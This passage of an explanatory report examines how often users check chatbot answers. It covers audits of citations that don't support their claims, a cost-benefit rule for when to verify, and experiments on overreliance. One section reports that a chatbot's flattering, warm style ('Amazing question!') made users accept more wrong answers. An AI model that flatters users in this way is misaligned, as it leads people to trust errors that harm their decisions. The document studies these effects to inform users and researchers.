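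The recent decline in cases shows how the count could mislead as a measure of checking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Meanwhile, AI use among young lawyers was rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If a better model halves *e*, the number of cases also halves, even if lawyers check no more than before.

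Some of the decline may also disappear as he finds more cases. The database held 690 cases in mid-December 2025, and he has logged 1,390 for 2026, which leaves 254 of the total unaccounted for. Some of these may date from the last two weeks of December, but many are probably older decisions that he found later. These late additions suggest that detection has at least some effect on the counts, although eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection explained the earlier rise, because few additional cases from 2023 and 2024 had turned up.

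Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right about invented citations that reach a judge, but unchecked answers could still be common. A lawyer who files ten citations from a chatbot without looking up any of them won't appear in the database if all ten happen to be real.

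## Audits of cited sources, and when a check is worth its cost

Charlotin's database contains only errors that somebody happened to notice. In an audit, researchers look for errors systematically by putting many questions to a chatbot or AI search system, opening the pages it cites and comparing them with its answers. This shows what a user would find by checking every link.

She might find that a page doesn't exist, that it exists but doesn't back the claim, or that it backs the claim but is a poor authority. The pages could also all be sound but the selection one-sided. The woman who takes sertraline, for example, might find a link to a page that doesn't exist, a health-service page that never mentions ibuprofen, a supplement seller's blog, or three accurate pages that all concern people who have never had an ulcer.

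### Invented sources and dead links

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini gave plausible links to pages that never existed, even though web retrieval should make invented pages rare. Some of the links seemed to lead to public broadcasters' own news sites. Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had removed articles without explanation.

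A dead link doesn't prove that a chatbot made up the page. Seo, Jeong and colleagues found in *Verified Misguidance* (2026) that between 2.1 and 15.5 percent of citations led to unreachable pages, depending on the model. One pointed to the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, an excellent source, at an address that had gone offline months earlier. The user can't check a claim through a dead link, whether the page was invented or moved, but she can often find a moved page by searching for its title.

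A source's name is a poor test of whether the source exists. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* reports quality scores, from 1 to 4, for 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave in July 2025. References from the Chinese chatbot Qwen had the second-highest average for authority (3.22) but the lowest for accuracy (2.27) and relevance (2.03). The researchers gave invented and unreachable references the minimum for accuracy and relevance but judged their authority from whatever details were available, so a reference could score well on authority even if it was invented or unreachable. CNTI's interviewees, who often judged an answer by the websites in its source list, would have found such references reassuring.

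### Real pages that do not back the claim

Seo and colleagues ran the largest of these audits. They took 11,200 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance from 28 expert communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They put every question to ten models with web search, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They downloaded the cited pages where they could and had a language model compare each page with the sentence that cited it.

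This produced 761,495 citations to judge. In 30.6 percent of them, the sentence seriously distorted the cited page or made a claim the page didn't contain. The rate ranged from 12.3 percent for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9 percent for the worst performer. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all.

The language model's judgments agreed closely with those of human annotators on samples of 200. A larger uncertainty is that Seo and colleagues couldn't download about 42 percent of the pages, many of them on forums that block automated visits. They argue that their failure rates are therefore too low, because forums are among the most problematic sources. That is convincing for the share of weak sources, but it is less clear that chatbots misreport forums more often than other pages. The test was also strict, because if a sentence has two links and each page supports half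 of it, both citations could fail.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a more lenient test and found a lower rate. They ran 55,393 trending Google searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, which produced 7,583 AI Overviews. They split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and had a language model look for support for each claim in any of the pages the overview cited. The model found no proper support for 11.0 percent of the claims. For 7.0 percent, no cited page mentioned the claim; for 2.7 percent, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4 percent, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

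Some of these failures came from the study's method rather than from Google. Xu and colleagues didn't read social media or video pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather forecasts also looked unsupported when the cited page changed before the researchers downloaded it.

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, wording each claim in several ways. The claims covered topics such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. Cited pages supported between 74 and 86 percent of the factual statements in the answers.

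For the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Journalists evaluated 2,709 answers. They didn't know which assistant had written each one, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025), which took part. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45 percent of answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31 percent.

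| Audit | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | The linked page doesn't back the sentence | 30.6% of citations |
| Xu and colleagues | The cited pages don't back the claim, or they conflict | 11.0% of claims |
| Vykopal and colleagues | No cited page backs the statement | 14–26% of statements, by assistant |
| EBU | A journalist finds a significant sourcing problem | 31% of answers |

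The rates differ partly because some are measured per answer and others per claim. A failure rate per answer will usually be higher, because an answer contains many claims. In Seo and colleagues' data, 71 to 96 percent of answers, depending on the model, had at least one citation that failed for any reason, including a weak source. The 96 percent is a share of answers to their test questions, although they describe it as a share of users.

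The EBU's 31 percent figure also depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. The broadcasters had told each assistant to use their own material "where possible". Gemini often used phrases like "according to" a broadcaster without giving a matching link, so the instruction may have caused some of the failures.

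The systems have also changed since 2025. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent in mid-2025. When the EBU called for stronger accountability from AI companies in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the previous year's figure of 45 percent, which describes models that their makers have since replaced.

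None of the sourcing rates measures how often answers are false, since an unsupported claim can be true and a well-supported one can repeat a mistake from the cited page. In an example from Seo and colleagues, all ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all their citations passed the check. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80 to 100 percent of their citations failed.

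### Weak sources

Seo and colleagues also judged whether each source was a suitable type for the subject. They relied on panels of specialists who had rated pairings of source type and subject, so a personal blog could be suitable for cooking but not for medicine. By this standard, 27.1 percent of citations came from unsuitable sources. The rate was nearly twice as high for subjects such as health, law and money as for others. Blogs and social media supplied 29 percent of all citations, company websites 21 percent, official institutions 18 percent and research publications 9 percent. Judging by type is crude because it ignores the quality of the individual page, so a careful blog by a pharmacist is rated unsuitable while an outdated government page is accepted.

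A chatbot can also cite the wrong kind of source. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as if it were news. When asked what Nvidia is famous for, Gemini took half its sources from Nvidia, and Germany's DW thought the answer read like a press release. Readers can easily spot these problems by opening the page, and sometimes just by reading its name.

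Deliberate propaganda is rarer but harder to recognise. Vykopal and colleagues rated news sources with Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for accuracy, and classified most other sources by type. Only 0.7 to 2.3 percent of the rated sources were low in credibility. But about one in seven conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, which cited an average of 14 and 20 sources per conversation, included a disinformation site. The share was about one in 25 for Perplexity and Qwen, which cited 6 and 8. Around three-quarters of the disinformation sources about the war in Ukraine had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. In 2026, Reporters Without Borders found chatbots still using material from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

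People who search without a chatbot still encounter weak sources. Xu and colleagues found that social media and similar platforms supplied 14 percent of the links in AI Overviews but 50 percent of the links on the same results pages. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, overview sources averaged 0.73 and first-page results 0.61. But the first three results, where people click most, averaged 0.75, slightly more than the overview sources for the same searches.

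In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 55,936 queries to six AI search systems and to Google and Bing in mid-2025. They found that the AI systems' sources were no more credible overall than Google and Bing's. Their credibility measure depends heavily on Wikipedia, which made up nearly a third of the rated sources and scored slightly below the midpoint. Someone who rates Wikipedia more highly would rank the systems differently.

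### Selections that no single click reveals

A user can open every link, find that each page backs its claim, and still be misled. In the EBU study, a Gemini answer about how long Vladimir Putin has been president cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. The pages may be accurate about dates, but they omitted the two constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office. A Belgian journalist noticed the omission because he or she already knew about the changes. Overall, the journalists found that 14 percent of answers had significant problems with missing context or perspectives.

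Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 4.3 links per AI answer, compared with 10.3 on a page of ordinary results. Of the Gemini answers with any rated source, 62 percent had only one. Of all the websites in the study, 37 percent appeared only in AI answers, and 38 percent appeared in both AI answers and ordinary results. Xu and colleagues similarly found that about 30 percent of the websites cited by AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

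These differences mean that a user who runs the same search on Google will often see different evidence, so searching is a better test of the chatbot's selection than clicking its links. They don't show that the AI selections were slanted. Sources that appear only in an AI answer can add something useful, and in Xu and colleagues' data they were slightly more credible than the rest.

The user's wording might also affect which sources a chatbot cites. Vykopal and colleagues wrote some prompts as a neutral fact-checker and others as someone who believed the false claim. For GPT-4o, 1.8 percent of sources had low credibility with the neutral prompts, compared with 2.7 percent with the believer's. The margins of error overlap, and Perplexity showed no such increase, so this is weak evidence that chatbots find worse sources for people who already believe a false claim.

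### A rule for when to check

Checking takes time, and most claims in these audits had support. Suppose a user has an answer that is wrong with probability *p*. She loses *L* if she acts on a wrong answer, and *c*, mostly in time, if she checks. A check finds an error, if there is one, with probability *d*.

If she doesn't check, her expected loss is *pL*. If she does, she pays *c* and still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so her expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is the better choice when

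*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, or more simply, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

This assumes that she checks before she acts and that the check never leads her to reject a right answer. If it sometimes does, she should add the expected loss from that mistake to *c*.

In this example, a user asks a chatbot one question about a film's release date and another about taking ibuprofen with sertraline. Xu and colleagues' audit can supply a rough *p* of 11 percent for claims in general and about 5 percent for health claims. The other numbers are invented. Getting the film's date wrong causes embarrassment that she values at $1. A serious stomach bleed does $20,000 of harm, counting treatment, lost work and suffering. One in 100 wrong answers about the drugs leads to a bleed, so *L* for that question is $200. The user values her time at $20 an hour. Checking the date takes her half a minute, reading the page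 that the chatbot cites about ibuprofen takes three minutes, and phoning a pharmacist takes ten.

| Check | *p* | *d* | *L* | *p* × *d* × *L* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film: open the link | 0.11 | 0.8 | $1 | $0.09 | $0.17 |
| Ibuprofen: read the cited page | 0.05 | 0.3 | $200 | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Ibuprofen: phone a pharmacist | 0.05 | 0.9 | $200 | $9.00 | $3.33 |

She should check the answer about ibuprofen but not the film's date, because the possible loss is 200 times as large, even though health claims fail less often. Phoning the pharmacist costs more than reading the page but has a larger net gain, $5.67 compared with $2.00. The page may support the claim without covering ulcers, whereas a pharmacist is likely to ask about them.

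How well a check works depends on the type of error. Clicking a link will nearly always reveal an invented page. To see whether a real page supports a claim, she has to find the relevant passage and read it. To recognise a weak source, she needs to know something about the publisher. Opening the links, however many she tries, is very unlikely to reveal that the selection is one-sided (*d* is close to zero). For that, she needs a separate search or someone who knows the subject.

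Whether the answer about the film is worth checking depends heavily on *p*. With Seo and colleagues' 30.6 percent, the expected benefit would be 24 cents and the check would be just worthwhile, though a few cents hardly matter. Phoning the pharmacist would remain worthwhile until *p* fell below about 2 percent. The bigger weakness in both cases is that *p* should be the chance that the answer is wrong for this user, but the audits measured missing support. For the woman with an ulcer, that chance is probably higher than 5 percent, because an answer can leave out her condition even if every claim in it is supported.

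### Why long reports are expensive to check

Checking a report with 60 citations takes two hours at two minutes per citation. It often takes longer, because one sentence may summarise several pages and some pages are behind paywalls. Some of the links may also serve no purpose. When asked about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity listed 19 web addresses but referred to only three in the text. Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look thoroughly researched but don't back its claims.

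Checking is no less necessary when an answer has more citations. Seo and colleagues found that 34 percent of citations misrepresented their source in answers with one to five citations, compared with 28 percent in answers with more than 20. But the share of citations to unsuitable sources rose from 22 to 32 percent.

A reader could check five of a report's 60 citations at random. If six of the 60 are bad, she has a 42 percent chance of finding at least one. If she finds none, she may trust the report more than she should.

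A failed spot check is more informative, because errors seem to cluster. If 11 percent of claims were unsupported and these were scattered at random, only about 22 percent of overviews with 13 claims, roughly the average number, would have none. Xu and colleagues found that 42 percent of overviews had none, while 2.7 percent had support for fewer than half their claims. Differences in length and topic explain some of this pattern, but a reader who finds one bad citation has good reason to suspect the rest of that answer.

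For most decisions, it makes more sense to check the claims the decision depends on than to check a random sample. A person who reads a 20-page report on mortgages to choose between a fixed and a variable rate may rely on only three or four of its claims. Checking those takes minutes, though it won't reveal a better option that the report left out.

### Guessing which answers are wrong

The rule requires *p* for the specific answer, but the user usually knows only an average at best. Suppose that half of her 100 answers each have a 2 percent chance of being wrong and the other half have a 20 percent chance, for an average of 11 percent. An error costs her $10, a check costs $1, and *d* is 0.8. Using the average, *p* × *d* × *L* is 88 cents, less than the cost of a check, so she checks nothing. If she could tell the groups apart, she would check only the 50 riskier answers, each with an expected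 benefit of $1.60, for a net gain of $30. If she checked the safer 50 by mistake, she would spend $50 to avoid $8 of expected losses.

Mistakes like this are likely because readers can tell little about an answer's quality from how it looks. Seo and colleagues conclude that no surface signal separates reliable citations from unreliable ones. Their fish-oil example supports this, as do Qwen's references, which combined high authority with low accuracy. Tone doesn't help much either. In the EBU study, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, and journalists complained of confident answers where a reporter would have written that nobody knew yet. Models vary widely in how often they guess when they lack a fact, but users can rarely tell from the wording that an answer is a guess.

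Users can judge whether to check an answer better from the question than from the answer itself. Excluding sourcing, the journalists found significant problems in 47 percent of answers about the death toll in Myanmar and 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9 percent of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Users can learn to expect more errors when a story is changing quickly, when the details are intricate or when facts are mixed with opinion.

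The company behind a chatbot also gives some indication of how good its citations are. In Seo and colleagues' data, differences between providers accounted for 88 to 96 percent of the variation in citation quality among models, although five companies are a small sample. The types of error also differed. Only 8 percent of GPT-5's citations came from unsuitable sources, but 42 percent misrepresented the page. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30 and 12 percent. GPT-5 users therefore had more reason to read the cited passages, and Claude Haiku users to check who had published them. Those models are already old, so users would need regular audits of current ones, preferably broken down by subject, to decide what to check.

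### Is unchecked reliance just ordinary trust?

Hardly anyone checks an encyclopedia's footnotes or calls a newspaper's sources, and nobody thinks such readers careless. Almost everything a person knows about history, medicine or distant countries comes from other people, and no one could verify more than a small part of it. On this view, the low rate of clicks on chatbot citations is unremarkable because people are trusting chatbots as they have always trusted older sources, and it is unfair to hold chatbots to a standard of checking that newspaper readers have never met.

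The usual reply is that ordinary sources give people grounds for trust that chatbot answers lack. A newspaper editor is responsible for what the paper prints and can lose a job or a lawsuit over it. Everyone reads the same article, so a correction can reach the people who read the mistake. Readers can also compare the newspaper's reputation with its record over many years.

Under the checking rule, a stable text matters because one check can benefit many readers. If *N* people read an article and one reader's complaint gets it corrected in time, that check can prevent an expected loss of up to *N* × *p* × *d* × *L*. With 10,000 readers, a check is worth somebody's trouble even when *L* is a few cents, and everyone else can reasonably rely on that person. For a chatbot's answer to a single user, *N* is 1. Developers learn from complaints and audits, which may improve later answers, but nobody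 sends corrections to the people who received the earlier ones.

Chatbots complicate the point about reputation because they borrow the reputations of their sources. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a survey suggesting that publishers' names help make AI answers plausible. But the publisher hasn't edited the sentence that carries its name. The EBU study found that 54 percent of Gemini's answers made incorrect or unverifiable claims about where information came from, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links with none from CBC. Even well-founded trust in the Canadian broadcaster would have given a reader no reason to trust that answer. In July 2026, Luis Jiménez of the EBU complained that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences" (Advanced Television). A chatbot's mistakes can also reduce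 trust in the publisher. In BBC research cited by the EBU study, 42 percent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

The lack of an accountable author is a weaker objection to chatbots than it seems, because people also rely on friends, forums and anonymous reviews, which have no editors. A chatbot should be compared with whatever the user would otherwise have read, and half the links on the results pages in Xu and colleagues' study led to social media and similar platforms. A good record can also justify trust without an accountable author, as it does for a thermometer. If independent audits showed that a chatbot was right 99 percent of the time about medicines, it would be reasonable to rely on it for most questions about them, even if no one was accountable for its answers.

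The argument from ordinary trust can't justify relying on unchecked answers to serious questions, because people don't rely on a single unchecked source for those. Patients ask for second opinions, and house buyers pay surveyors even when they believe the seller. The argument is sound for small questions. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, criticizes users' tolerance of unreliable answers, but by the checking rule, many of those users are right not to spend a minute checking for a mistake that would cost them ten cents.

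They can still misjudge whether to check an answer if they count only their own losses. The woman with the sore back may decide that the risk to her is small, take one tablet and be fine. But when she forwards the answer to her sister, *L* also includes the possible harm to her sister, who may assume that someone has already checked it.

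## Experiments in which the chatbot is sometimes wrong

In experiments, people accept between about a third and four-fifths of the wrong answers they get from a chatbot, depending on the task. Researchers can count these cases of overreliance because they plant the errors themselves. They typically prepare a right and a wrong answer to each question and randomly choose which one a participant sees.

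Some people would have been wrong even without the chatbot, so the best experiments include a group that works without it. Suppose 24 of 40 people repeat a chatbot's wrong answer, an overreliance rate of 60 percent. If 10 of another 40 people give the same wrong answer without the chatbot, it probably misled only about 14 of the 24.

### Six questions with the web at hand

Yazan and colleagues, who tracked browsing with an extension, had no group working without the chatbot, but they let people check answers however they liked. Their 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions with four options. The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones, all with working links. One question asked which animals, other than primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot gave about half the participants the right answer, bottlenose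 dolphins, and gave the rest a wrong one, Asian elephants.

Participants could partly tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. The odds that they agreed with it were about three times as high when it was right. Based on the regression models, a typical person using a neutral-sounding chatbot would accept about 75 percent of its right answers and 35 percent of its wrong ones. These are rough estimates, and the second could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 55 percent. After a wrong answer, the same person would choose the correct option only about 15 percent of the time. Someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of two other wrong options.

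Most participants either checked ordinary websites for all six questions (82 people) or never did (63). Only 54 checked them for some questions and not others, yet 115 said afterwards that they checked under certain conditions. Some of them may have been thinking of other kinds of checks, such as asking another chatbot.

In one experiment, whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether people checked its answers. The medical-question experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* also found no reliable difference in checking between right and wrong answers among people who saw no display of the chatbot's uncertainty.

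### Why asking another AI seemed to help

People who opened more AI sources, such as other chatbots or Google's AI summaries, answered more questions correctly. Visiting ordinary websites was not associated with accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI tool could be an alternative to web search. Their data support this only weakly, because participants chose their own sources, and those who consulted AI may have differed from the others in ways that affected their accuracy.

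A comparison within each person supports the same conclusion. People who generally opened more AI pages were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on questions for which they opened more pages than their own average. If the pages had supplied the right answers, accuracy should have risen on those questions.

The association was also clear only when the original chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the estimated benefit was small and could easily have been due to chance. Consulting a second AI seems to have reassured people about right answers more than it helped them spot wrong ones.

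The researchers used only six questions, which they chose because web sources conflict on the answers. For each wrong answer, they used the most common misleading answer in search results, so a web search was likely to lead people back to the same mistake. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted France in 2009 as correct, but many sources credit Estonia in 2000. Web search might have worked much better on questions with a clear answer on an official website.

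### A warm tone

Half the participants used a chatbot that gave the same facts as the neutral one but in a friendlier style. It opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the friendlier chatbot. For the typical person described above, that would raise the share of wrong answers accepted from about 35 to 53 percent. The data are compatible with a much smaller effect or one nearly twice as large.

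Warmth didn't measurably change how often people checked or how often they were right. Only seven people mentioned it when they explained their decisions, and four of them disliked it. Yazan and colleagues therefore call its influence indirect. They think it makes people more likely to believe the chatbot when they have found conflicting information and don't know which source to trust.

The effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, which they also emphasise, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold. Warmth may simply make people more likely to agree with the chatbot, which would help them when it is right and hurt them when it is wrong. Participants also rated the neutral version 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, so the experiment compared a warm chatbot with a fairly warm one.

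### Puzzles that people could solve themselves

People also follow wrong answers they could check with simple arithmetic. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with seven puzzles from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

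Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful.

| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
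|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

These figures include puzzles where people had the chatbot but didn't open it, which happened on nearly half the puzzles in the first experiment. When people did consult it, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. The 80 percent overstates its influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm. The gain from right answers was larger, so people with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time still solved slightly more puzzles than people working alone.

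People's confidence rose more than their accuracy. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, and those without it at 65 percent. Confidence did not clearly fall among those who happened to get more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using AI as an aid while continuing to think. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and were given a wrong answer followed it 73 percent of the time. They overrode it and solved the puzzle 20 percent of the time, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong 7 percent of the time. But people's answers don't show how much they thought. Someone who works out 10 cents on their own, then sees the chatbot give the same answer, has made a reasoning error but hasn't adopted the AI's answer without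 thinking.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The share who solved a puzzle without the chatbot fell from 47 to 33 percent. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71 percent of the puzzles when it was right and only 12 percent when it was wrong. Being in a hurry could therefore make a reliable chatbot more useful and an unreliable one more harmful.

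In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20 percent in the control group. This is a large improvement, but they also did much better on a puzzle without the chatbot, so the money and feedback seem to have made them think harder in general. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the control group and about 19 in the group given money and feedback. That difference could be due to chance, since each person did only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that wrong advice did less harm to the people given money and feedback.

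### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person can accept a chatbot's answer, reject it, or decide that she doesn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied the third response in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose a model that almost always got them wrong.

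In the first experiment, people without AI answered "I don't know" to 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for people who could ask the AI. In a repeat of the experiment with prewritten wrong answers, the figures were 44 percent without AI and 3 percent with it. In a later experiment, people with AI got 10 percent of the questions right, while people without it got 28 percent. Yet people with AI were more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30.

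Some participants won 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know." With money at stake, people asked the AI for slightly less advice and answered 17 percent of the questions correctly. They still said "I don't know" only 2 percent of the time, so they lost about six cents per question on average, more than if they had declined every question. When the researchers repeated the rules before each question in the next experiment, the share of "I don't know" answers rose to 8 percent, far below the 41 percent among people without AI.

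The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, as a search engine does with its summaries. When no money was at stake, people who saw the AI's answer said "I don't know" to 1 percent of questions, compared with 35 percent for people who saw no AI answer. So the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for help.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found chatbots reliable could reasonably expect one to know more than she does about a film she has never seen. Her high confidence in an answer she has no other evidence for is more clearly a mistake.

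### Convincing explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on AI fact-checking in which the errors were the model's own. Eighty paid online workers judged whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a collection written to fool people, and half were false. Some workers read an explanation by GPT-3.5, which reached the wrong verdict on 22 percent of the claims. Others read ten passages from Wikipedia.

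| Help available | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | not reported |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

The figures for people without an explanation are for the same claims, so the columns can be compared. Overall, people with explanations and people with passages were about equally accurate (74 and 73 percent), and explanations saved a minute and a half per claim. Explanations helped with most claims but made people less accurate than a coin toss on the rest, a danger the overall average does not show. Adding the passages to the explanation eliminated the time savings and did not clearly improve accuracy.

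People who caught a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, the model called a claim false and then gave facts that supported the claim. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which removes one of the few clues for a reader who doesn't know the subject.

*To Believe or Not To Believe (2026)* reports a similar result from a more recent experiment, in which people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Those who saw passages retrieved from the document worked faster than those who had the whole text, and did about equally well. Those who saw an AI explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also fast, but they relied on the explanation too much and made more mistakes. Longer answers seemed to make this worse.

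Most of these tasks have one short answer, but everyday work with a chatbot often produces a page of text. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models (2026)* reports a laboratory experiment in which researchers planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's replies and measured how much of it ended up in people's finished work. Participants had a search engine open beside the chatbot. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors (2026)*, the 77 participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who overrelied on the chatbot often skipped reading the task carefully and copied whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over the misinformation but accepted it.

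### When looking it up makes things worse

*Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025) found no evidence that more extensive checking led to more correct answers on health questions, particularly the difficult ones, although people in doubt are usually advised to search the web. One participant asked the chatbot for studies that supported its claim and reached the right answer, but a single success can't show whether this works in general.

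Searching online can even increase belief in false news. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge recent news articles that professional fact-checkers also rated. In the first of five experiments, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true. The increase was 6.6 to 7.1 points in the next three and 10.7 points in the last, which required participants to search.

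In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 percent changed their verdict to true. Only 5.8 percent of those who had believed a false article changed their verdict to false. The effect persisted when other people judged the same articles three to six months later, despite the extra time for fact-checkers to publish corrections.

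Aslett and colleagues think the cause is what they call data voids, subjects on which a search mostly finds unreliable pages. One false article predicted an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that full phrase, 63 percent returned an unreliable news site, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered". Across all the articles, 77 percent of searches that copied a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. Belief in false articles rose among people who saw poor results but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people's own search terms partly determined what they saw.

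A person who checks a chatbot's answer can make the same mistake by pasting its sentence into a search engine. If the woman who takes sertraline searches for "ibuprofen usually fine with sertraline", she is likely to find pages that use similar words. A search for "sertraline ibuprofen bleeding risk" would be more likely to turn up the opposite view.

These experiments are not a case against searching in general, because searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the last. Someone who mostly reads true news might be right more often with searching than without it. The articles were also popular recent news, where false stories can spread before anyone corrects them, while a question about a well-known drug has better sources.

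Some evidence points in the other direction. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching the internet; their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already doubted the videos before they searched. Searching may help people more to confirm a suspicion than to form one, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

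### Who checks, and who catches errors

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether someone visited ordinary websites. People with high trust were less likely to visit them and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more also consulted it more often and followed more of its wrong answers.

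Whether trusting the chatbot hurts depends on whether its answer is right. The table shows how a person's odds of answering correctly changed in Yazan and colleagues' models when the person scored one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the gap between an average person and someone who outscores five people in six.

| Participant's rating | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 times as high | 0.7 times as high |
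| Familiarity with the topic | 1.4 times as high | 0.6 times as high |
| Familiarity with AI terms | No clear change | 1.5 times as high |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.2 times as high | 2.5 times as high |

Familiarity with AI terms was the only one of the four that helped people when the chatbot was wrong without clearly hurting them when it was right. The researchers measured it by asking how well people knew words such as "hallucination" and "token". People who knew these words checked no more often than others, so they may have been better at judging what they found. Knowing the words could also reflect education or general ability, so teaching them might not make people more accurate.

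The result for topic knowledge is surprising, since people who know a subject should be better at spotting errors in it. But hardly anyone in this experiment knew much about the topics. Average familiarity was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, so even people with higher scores often knew only a little. Someone who has heard about elephants and mirrors may accept the wrong answer because it seems familiar, while a biologist who knows the studies would probably reject it. Weak knowledge can also lead people to reject right answers. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who rejected a correct AI explanation most often relied on a guess or on what they thought they knew.

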